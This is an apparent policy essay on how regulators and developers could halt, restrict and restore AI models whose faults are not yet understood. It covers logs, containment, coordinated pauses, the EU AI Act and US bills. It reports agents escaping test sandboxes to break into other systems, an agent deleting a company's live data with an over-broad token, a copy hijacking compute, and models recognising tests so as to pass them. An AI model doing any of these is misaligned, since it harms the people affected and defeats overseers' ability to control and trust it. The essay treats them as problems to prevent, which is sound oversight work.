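Another drug-safety guide, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, advises anyone who reads "no serious adverse effects" to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for them. If a check catches only half of all failures, the upper limit on the failure rate doubles from 3/n to 6/n. Passing tests is also weaker evidence if the model can recognise them. If a model recognised 45% of the tests and always behaved well in those, only about 1,650 of the 3,000 runs would be evidence about its normal behaviour. A model that recognised every test could pass them all and still fail in use.

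### Stopping a model that people depend on

Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours in 2016, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days in 2022, so few customers had time to build anything on either. Today, suddenly stopping a deployed model may break a hospital's software or leave a company's support desk without its main tool, and whoever issues a stop order has to take that harm into account.

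*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) proposed an early, detailed plan for such cases. It suggested that, short of shutting a model down, a developer could block certain users, limit how often people use the model, remove features or forbid high-stakes uses. The developer could also stop the model from browsing the web, running code or setting itself new tasks. With these options, a developer can keep a chat service running while removing an agent's power to act.

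The plan also asks developers and customers to agree in advance on fallbacks, such as an earlier model, ordinary software or human staff. Contracts should allow for interruptions, because a promise of constant availability pressures the developer to restore a dangerous model. In one hypothetical scenario, a model starts giving irrelevant answers in the middle of the night. An automatic limit cuts off everyone except a list of essential customers, who keep receiving bad answers. The head of the security team shuts the model down while the chief executive is asleep and the cause is still unknown.

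The company later finds that one copy had been hijacking requests to other copies to gain computing power. It doesn't restore an earlier model, because that one might do the same. In this scenario, exempting the essential customers keeps their service running but leaves them exposed to the fault. They would have been safer with a fallback that did not use the model. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI security, similarly recommends manual or reduced operation as part of the response for critical infrastructure.

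Written plans may not work under pressure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of company policies, scored Anthropic's incident procedures at 50%, partly because Anthropic promised in its policy to develop procedures but described no existing ones. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for standard playbooks and for exercises that simulate events such as the theft of a model. The Fable 5 shutdown the following June gave Anthropic some real practice.

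Some failures may develop too quickly for people to meet and decide on a response. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) recommends automatic circuit-breakers, like those that halt stock trading, for accidents in which interacting AI systems get out of control, and a planned series of increasingly severe measures for an AI system that deliberately resists control. The plan concerns catastrophes, but circuit-breakers would also suit smaller failures. On the first day, nobody may know whether a failure was accidental, so the better first step is a restriction that works in either case, such as removing access to an important database.

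### Hosted models and downloaded weights

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can cut off access in minutes. But people also need time to decide, warn customers and keep the service stable, so the Fable 5 shutdown took hours and the GPT-4o rollback took about a day.

An order can do much less once people have downloaded a model's weights. Nobody has a complete list of the copies, and a user can keep running one after the developer withdraws the model. O'Brien and colleagues left such models out of their plan because the restrictions would be "largely unenforceable". The developer can publish a warning and a corrected version, but it cannot make anyone switch.

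A cloud company could identify a customer who runs a dangerous model at scale and stop the service. O'Brien and colleagues expected most large-scale use of AI to run on rented computers, even when the weights are public. But a cloud company could not stop someone from running a copy on a private machine. Developers who publish weights give up most of the means of correcting a mistake afterwards, so they need stronger evidence of safety before release.

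### Ending an order when the cause is still unknown

The earlier cases suggest several criteria for lifting a stop order before the root cause is known. An operator can restore an earlier version, as with the A320, or replace the suspect part, as with the MD-11. Officials can measure how often the harm occurs and judge whether the benefits outweigh it, as they did with the vaccine. Engineers can also contain the effects of a failure, as Boeing did with the 787's battery.

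Containment suits AI well because developers often cannot find the part of a model that causes a behaviour. If an agent deletes files for unknown reasons, its operator can require a person to approve each deletion, and if it contacts strangers, the operator can remove its access to email. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic took a similar approach to its riskier training environments after the summer's break-ins.

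Unlike a battery in a steel box, an AI model can find a way out of its containment, as OpenAI's agents did with their sandbox. A barrier that has held in routine use may fail when a model tries hard to complete a task, so developers need to attack the barrier themselves before they rely on it.

Gruetzemacher warns that lifting containment without removing the threat restores the earlier situation. This is a good reason to keep a safeguard that is easy to maintain in place after the rest of the order ends. O'Brien and colleagues recommend extensive tests before a withdrawn model returns, ideally with outside experts, and a very high bar for any model found to be capable of causing a catastrophe.

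### Keeping the evidence

Ezell and colleagues list the information investigators need to work out why an agent failed: its prompts, the web pages and files it read, its written reasoning, its actions and any errors from its tools. Investigators also need the exact model version, its settings and a record of recent changes. Without this information, they may be unable to tell whether the model or a tool caused the failure.

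Logs can disappear quickly. In 2025 Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers agreements under which they stored nothing. An investigator who asked for records five weeks after a failure might find none. The first instruction after a serious incident should therefore be to stop deleting the relevant logs. The burden is small, and a later order can't restore logs that have already been deleted.

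Storing all logs forever would put people's private conversations at risk. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete records for a limited period and extending it when an investigation needs more time. Developers could also keep logs longer when agents handle money or have access to users' accounts. The people involved can also provide evidence, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) recommends reviews that do not assign blame, since staff are then more likely to describe their own mistakes.

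### Pausing several developers at once

If a defect comes from a common training method, other developers' models may have it too. In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer should pause certain work on it and notify other developers, who would pause related work. They would all resume once they had adequate precautions in place. A failed test would be enough to start the process, so developers could act before an accident.

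One difficulty is that a cautious company may withdraw a model and lose its customers to a competitor whose model has the same weakness. O'Brien and colleagues suggested that developers could pool some of the losses, as shipowners do through mutual insurance clubs. Such a fund would need strict rules to stop careless developers from relying on careful ones to pay for their mistakes.

A joint pause is justified only if the developers share the suspected fault. It would make sense for a dangerous ability that several models have, or for a flaw in a widely used training method. It would have been wasteful in August 2025, when faults in Anthropic's own servers made Claude's answers worse. The break-ins of July 2026 were an intermediate case, since several developers had used the same outside tester but had trained their models separately.

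### The limits of the aviation comparison

A sceptic could object that airworthiness directives depend on conditions that AI systems don't meet. An aircraft's type design changes slowly and with the regulator's knowledge. An AI developer may change a model, its system prompt and its filters within one week, and customers add their own instructions and tools, so two companies using the same model may have systems that behave quite differently.

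Deployed AI systems have no approved baseline, but an order can name a version instead, as EASA's did for the A320. AI developers can identify which version handled each request if they keep good records. They can also keep that version unchanged during an investigation, which is easier than keeping 6,000 aircraft in the same condition. Customers' own tools are harder to track, so an order may have to cover anyone who gives a model a certain kind of access.

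A more serious problem is that there is no agreed definition of an unsafe condition for AI systems. European aviation officials have a numerical safety target, but nobody has agreed how often an AI agent may delete the wrong file. Sidhu and colleagues found that even the word "incident" has no settled meaning. The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident by harm that has already happened, such as a death. California's law also counts some cases in which a model deceives its developer and materially raises the risk of catastrophe, even if nobody is hurt. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, includes events that nearly caused harm.

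All of these definitions describe events, whereas a directive concerns the state of a product. Under the EU definition, the reported weakness in Fable 5 would not have been a serious incident, because nobody was known to have been harmed. Officials can define an unsafe condition for a single order without settling what counts as unsafe in general. For example, "agents that can delete customers' live data without a person's approval" is specific enough to act on, and few people would dispute that it is unsafe once an agent has done so.

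It is harder to decide whether a vague tendency, such as flattery or recklessness, is bad enough to justify a stop. Aviation regulators can draw on decades of reports about failures and near misses, and on a count of flying hours. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for reporting near misses in AI. Without one, officials often know that something went wrong but not how often.

*Beyond Training* (2026) finds aviation most useful as a model for incident reporting and doubts that any older industry offers a complete template for AI. That seems about right. The drilling halt and the vaccine pause did not rely on a type design, as aircraft groundings do, but officials could still explain what each order covered and why. Officials can do the same for AI systems, but their orders will rest on weaker estimates of risk than most groundings do.

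### An agent deletes a company's data

PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies, lost its live database and backups on 24 April 2026. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports founder Jer Crane's account that an agent in the programming tool Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted them in nine seconds. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* adds that the agent was trying to get around a credentials problem in a test environment. It found an access token with far broader permissions than anyone had intended. The cloud platform required no confirmation, and the backups were on the same storage volume as the data. The model, the token and the platform all contributed, so no one could tell from the outcome alone which one to correct.

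Now imagine a similar failure with less information. An accounting firm asks an agent to archive old invoices, and it deletes the records of the firm's current customers. The agent runs on a hosted model, Model A, through a programming tool that also works with other models. The developer updated Model A six days ago. Agents that use Model A and can delete data run 100,000 sessions a day. A reasonable set of orders would be:

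| | Scope | Action | Exit criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day | Agents that use Model A or the tool and can delete live data | Block deletions and preserve logs | For each customer, enforced human approval and a backup the agent cannot reach |
| First week | Those agents that use Model A | Return to the previous version and keep human approval | A corrected version is ready for a supervised trial |
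| First month | The same agents | Run the corrected version, with a person approving every deletion | No unrequested deletion attempted in 2.4 million sessions |

On the first day, either Model A or the tool could be at fault, so the order covers both. It does not apply to ordinary chat users because they have not given the model any power to delete data. Staff can still delete files by hand, so blocking deletions by the agent causes little disruption, and the break-even rule requires little evidence for such a restriction. The database software must enforce the block because the agent may not follow an instruction in the prompt. If another deletion gets past the block, or several firms report losses that day, the developer should stop all agents that use Model A.

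During the first week, the developer searches its logs, which go back 30 days. Suppose it finds 12 deletions that nobody requested, all in the 600,000 sessions since the update, or one in 50,000. At that rate, the previous version's 2.4 million sessions would have produced about 48, but the search finds none. By the 3/n rule, the previous version's rate is probably below one in 800,000, or below one in 400,000 if the search catches only half of such deletions. This is strong evidence against the update and a good reason to return to the previous version.

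Suppose also that the 12 cases involved several programming tools, and that the tool's maker finds no similar deletion in 900,000 sessions with other models. The restriction on those models can then end. The developer should meanwhile search for other kinds of damage, such as payments nobody requested, because a fault in the weights may affect more than deletion. Customers who asked the developer not to store their logs will have to search those logs themselves.

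By the end of the month, engineers have trained a corrected version but still can't say which part of the update caused the deletions. They recreate the 12 recorded situations and run the new version 3,000 times without a failure. This puts an upper bound of about one in 1,000 on the failure rate in those situations, provided the model does not detect the test and behave better because of it. The result justifies a supervised trial but not removing the safeguards.

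In the trial, a person has to approve every deletion. Customers also keep their separate backups, because busy staff may approve a request without reading it. At 100,000 sessions a day, the developer needs 24 days to collect as much evidence about the corrected version as it had about the old one. If it tried the corrected version on only a tenth of the sessions, it would need eight months. If the agent attempts one deletion that nobody requested, the developer returns to the previous version and the count starts again.

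## Who can issue such an order to an AI developer

In the accounting-firm example, the developer can impose every restriction itself because it runs the model. If it refused, officials would need a legal power to compel it. The European Union has such a power for general-purpose models. The United States has no general equivalent of the airworthiness directive, and the United Kingdom relies on regulators that Parliament set up for other purposes.

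### The EU's powers over general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, separately from the systems companies build on them. The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules on these models since 2 August 2026, mainly through its AI Office.

Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and other information it needs to check a developer's compliance. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Commission must set a deadline in each request and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the AI Office test the model itself or appoint outside experts, with access to the source code if necessary. The AI Office can also test a model to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a danger of large-scale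 harm from the most capable models. Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it.

Under Article 93, the Commission can request measures to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on restriction, withdrawal and recall requires only that the request be "necessary and appropriate", as every request under the article must be. Read literally, the article requires an evaluation before the Commission can ask for a better filter but not before it can ask for a recall. A court would probably still expect strong evidence for a recall, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate. Neither request requires the Commission to know why the model failed.

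The Commission must give exact reasons for a measure and normally allow the developer at least ten working days to respond. In an emergency it can act first and hear the developer afterwards. It cannot switch a model off itself, but a developer that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer can challenge a measure in the EU's courts, but this does not normally suspend it.

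Before August the Commission depended on companies' goodwill. In May it had met Anthropic four or five times about its Mythos model without securing access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*. The AI Office sent its first formal requests in late August. On 14 October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that they covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models, but she did not name the recipients. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that they included OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Both companies had already volunteered documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient.

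### Models that escape from a test

The requests have started a dispute about whether the Act applies to those break-ins. It excludes research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market, and the agents escaped during tests, so some lawyers argue that the Commission has no authority over the incidents. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* replied that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market.

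The official's reading makes practical sense, since an agent that breaks into Hugging Face harms outsiders whether or not it has been released as a product. But the Act makes no exception for tests that go wrong. It does make one for testing "in real world conditions", which it defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. An accidental escape is hard to fit into that definition.

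The lawyers' argument is weaker for a model already on sale, because the exclusion covers only work done before release. OpenAI was testing two models when its agents attacked Hugging Face, and CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes only one of them as unreleased. The Commission can also ask how a developer protects and monitors its released models, regardless of what happened in internal testing. It would have much more trouble using Article 93 to halt an internal test, because a company cannot withdraw or recall a model it has never put on the market.

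### AI systems already in use in Europe

National authorities oversee most systems built on these models. If an authority has sufficient reason to think that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must evaluate the system. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the authority can order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most.

Article 82 comes closer to an airworthiness directive. It lets an authority demand action on a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, if the system complies with every rule but is still dangerous. The Act's duties for high-risk systems are still being phased in. They include reporting serious incidents, normally within 15 days, or within two days if critical infrastructure is seriously disrupted. After an incident, the provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that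 could hide the cause, which would prevent a hasty rollback from destroying evidence.

Regulators can act more quickly under older laws. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data while it investigated suspected privacy violations, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. In April the authority listed its conditions for lifting the order, and the service returned later that month. Because the order was based on privacy law, a similar one would be of little use against an agent that deletes company records.

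### State reporting laws and the White House accord

US regulators can act on AI in products they already oversee, such as robotaxis. For other models, the government has had to improvise, as it did in June when the Commerce Department used export controls against Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

State laws mainly require developers to provide information, and neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act lets officials stop a model. SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the largest models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and allows 72 hours for incident reports.

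SB 53 also defines incidents narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the Hugging Face break-in may not have qualified. The law requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, but these can be vague. In February a watchdog, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that can work independently for long periods, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous".

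At the federal level, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary, on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose auditors before they know exactly what the auditors must check. If an auditor finds a dangerous fault, the accord gives no one the legal power to order the company to fix it.

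Voluntary arrangements with the government can be hard to refuse. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, calls the framework in the June executive order a de facto licensing regime. OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 that month at the government's request, which supports this view.

### California's suit against OpenAI

States can also ask a court for an order under general laws. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging unfair business practices and a public nuisance. California is asking the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation. No court has ruled on the claims.

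In its lawsuit against OpenAI, California does not have to prove why the agents attacked. The state alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). If the court agrees, it could require better isolation and monitoring without deciding whether training had made the models reckless. OpenAI responded that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI laboratory had found.

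Lawsuits are limited as precautionary orders because an injunction against OpenAI would not bind Anthropic or Google, even if their tests had the same weakness. Bonta also sued almost four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack. He had moved faster in January, when he sent xAI a letter demanding that it stop the creation of sexual deepfakes and child abuse material, days after announcing an investigation (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). The letter was not a court order, and he could send it quickly because the conduct was plainly harmful and he did not need to predict a failure.

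### Two bills before Congress

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan U.S. House bill from July, contains the closest American proposal to a directive power. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as a present or impending, foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

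The secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, before completing a technical assessment. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the secretary would then have 30 days to decide and would bear the burden of showing adequate evidence. The provisional order would last at most 45 days, so if both sides used all their time, the secretary would have only five days left to issue a final order. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed on new findings.

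Every order would have to state the criteria for lifting it, which Lutnick's June letter did not. The secretary could also restrict only a particular use, or only copies without a specified safeguard. But no court could review a provisional order before a final one replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. The developer might never get an ordinary court ruling on whether a short shutdown, such as Fable 5's 18 days offline, was justified, because the secretary could let the provisional order lapse without issuing a final one.

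The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a 2026 U.S. House bill from Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican), would require large AI companies to keep a working means of shutting down their systems. After a "covered incident", the homeland security secretary could order proportionate action, from suspending an account to a full shutdown. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating data. It could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but the order would have no expiry date.

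This bill requires an incident to have happened, but a model concealing its actions from a monitoring system would count even if nobody was hurt. The secretary could act only against the company involved. If two developers had used the same flawed training method and only one's model had failed, the secretary could not act against the other developer.

Incidents inside "structured testing" do not count either. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began in such a test, with an unreleased model. Lieu could argue that the exemption ended when the agents escaped, since the bill defines one kind of structured testing, red-teaming, as happening in a controlled environment. Settling this in the bill's text would be better than repeating the European dispute in an American court. Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before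 the session ends, but in late November it was still in committee.

### Anthropic's draft and the test of imminent risk

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October. Only the Commerce Department could seek to block a model under the bill, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the department would need to show a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

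Each part of this test is hard to meet while the cause is unknown. Officials must predict when the fault will recur to show that a catastrophe is imminent, and they must know what the fault can affect to show how many people it might kill. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, says officials would also have to explain why no alternative would prevent the harm, and the judge would weigh the harm to the developer. Ruling out alternatives is especially difficult early on, because nobody can say whether a filter would stop the fault until they understand it.

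Suppose engineers see a 1% chance that an unexplained fault will lead to a $10 billion cyberattack within a month. Restricting the model for that month would prevent the attack and cost $20 million, which is worthwhile if the chance of an attack is above 0.2%. But a judge might well decide that a 1% chance is not "imminent". The casualty threshold would also exclude serious accidents. The Louisville crash killed 15 people, so the FAA might not have been able to ground the MD-11 under a similar test.

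Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that none of the incidents AI companies have disclosed caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. The draft could still apply, since its test concerns risk rather than harm already done, but officials would have to use small incidents to argue that there is a risk of a very large one.

Anthropic has good reason to want a judge involved. Its models went offline in June under an order that gave no specific facts. Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026) reports that a court has struck down the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI considers the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, but he acknowledges that someone who takes safety seriously might still limit emergency powers that a president could use against a disfavoured company.

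Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, has defended the court's role while agreeing that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He compared the proposal to emergency action on workplace hazards. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answers that officials should be able to take a dangerous model down first and argue afterwards, because some AI disasters could be irreversible. He also notes that US workplace safety law lets a judge issue a restraining order lasting up to five days without first notifying the employer.

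I think that example suggests a compromise. A judge can act within hours if the law requires only modest evidence and limits the first order to a few days. The main fault of Anthropic's draft is how much officials must prove, and removing the judge is only one way to correct that. Cimino has said that Anthropic will reconsider the thresholds and its approach to blocking models. *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики* (2026) reports that the company had not yet produced a final version.

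The existing EU power and the three American proposals compare as follows:

| | Who decides | What they must find | When a court can review it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, withdrawal or recall | European Commission | The measure is necessary and appropriate | After the measure |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk, on a preliminary view at first | After a final order |
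| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland security secretary | A covered incident has occurred | Within 60 days of the order |
| Anthropic's draft | Federal judge | Imminent risk above the damage or casualty threshold | Before any order |

### Existing powers in the United Kingdom

The UK has no law that lets ministers suspend a general-purpose AI model because it is dangerous. Its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with developers and cannot order a developer to do anything.

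Other British regulators can act quickly within their own fields. A health and safety inspector who believes that work involves a risk of serious personal injury can stop it immediately. The employer can appeal to a tribunal, but the ban normally stays in force during the appeal. An inspector could use this power on a warehouse robot whose failure nobody could explain, but not on a chatbot that helps hackers. The data protection regulator can order a company to stop processing personal data, and in urgent cases it can give as little as 24 hours' notice.

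A parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill in September 2026. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should be agreed first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Burnham plans to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a compact on human oversight and the disclosure of incidents. Such a compact could help with a fault that affects developers in several countries, but until Parliament acts, British officials would have to find an existing law that applies or ask the developer to withdraw a dangerous model.

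### Designing an AI directive

A law modelled on the airworthiness directive could require officials to make the same two findings: that one AI system has an unsafe condition and that others are likely to share it. Under the break-even rule, orders that impose little burden need less evidence, so a credible report should be enough for an order to preserve logs or search them for similar failures. Before stopping a model that hospitals use, officials should have to estimate, if only as a range, the probability of a shared defect and the harm from stopping the model and from leaving it running. The FRONTIER Act sets the same threshold for a narrow restriction as for a full suspension, which could discourage officials from choosing the milder measure early.

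The first order should expire within weeks, so that a poorly supported order does not stay in force just because officials do nothing. Renewal should depend on whether the unsafe condition remains, not on whether investigators have found its cause. Under the FRONTIER Act's timetable, a grounding as long as the 737 MAX's, which lasted 20 months, would have needed a final order and six renewals. That is a reasonable amount of work to require of officials who keep a product off the market for that long. But each time they would have to find that a catastrophe was *imminent*, which could be hard to show for a model that had been switched off for a year.

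The issuer should publish its reasons at once, including the feature the models share and the condition for lifting the order. The FRONTIER Act requires publication only of final orders, so for the first 45 days other developers might not learn that their models had the same fault. Officials could share the details of a working attack only with developers. Reasons written on the day of the order would also give a court something to review. The Interior Department largely failed to provide this for its first drilling halt.

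Developers and their customers should be able to propose another way to comply, as aircraft operators can. The FRONTIER Act gives the secretary 14 days to answer a developer's request to lift all or part of an order, but hospitals and other customers would need a similar process. The agency would also need enough technical staff to judge these proposals quickly.

The law should protect companies that report a fault early. OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, and the figure now appears in the state's complaint. Other companies may conclude that it is safer not to count such incidents. In US aviation, pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential NASA programme can usually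 avoid a penalty. The AI Kill Switch Act would make voluntary disclosure only one factor in setting a fine.

A similar rule for AI should reduce penalties for companies that report failures promptly and honestly. The precautionary order should still apply to them, since their models may be dangerous. It should also cover every other developer whose systems share the fault, so that reporting first does not put a company at a disadvantage.
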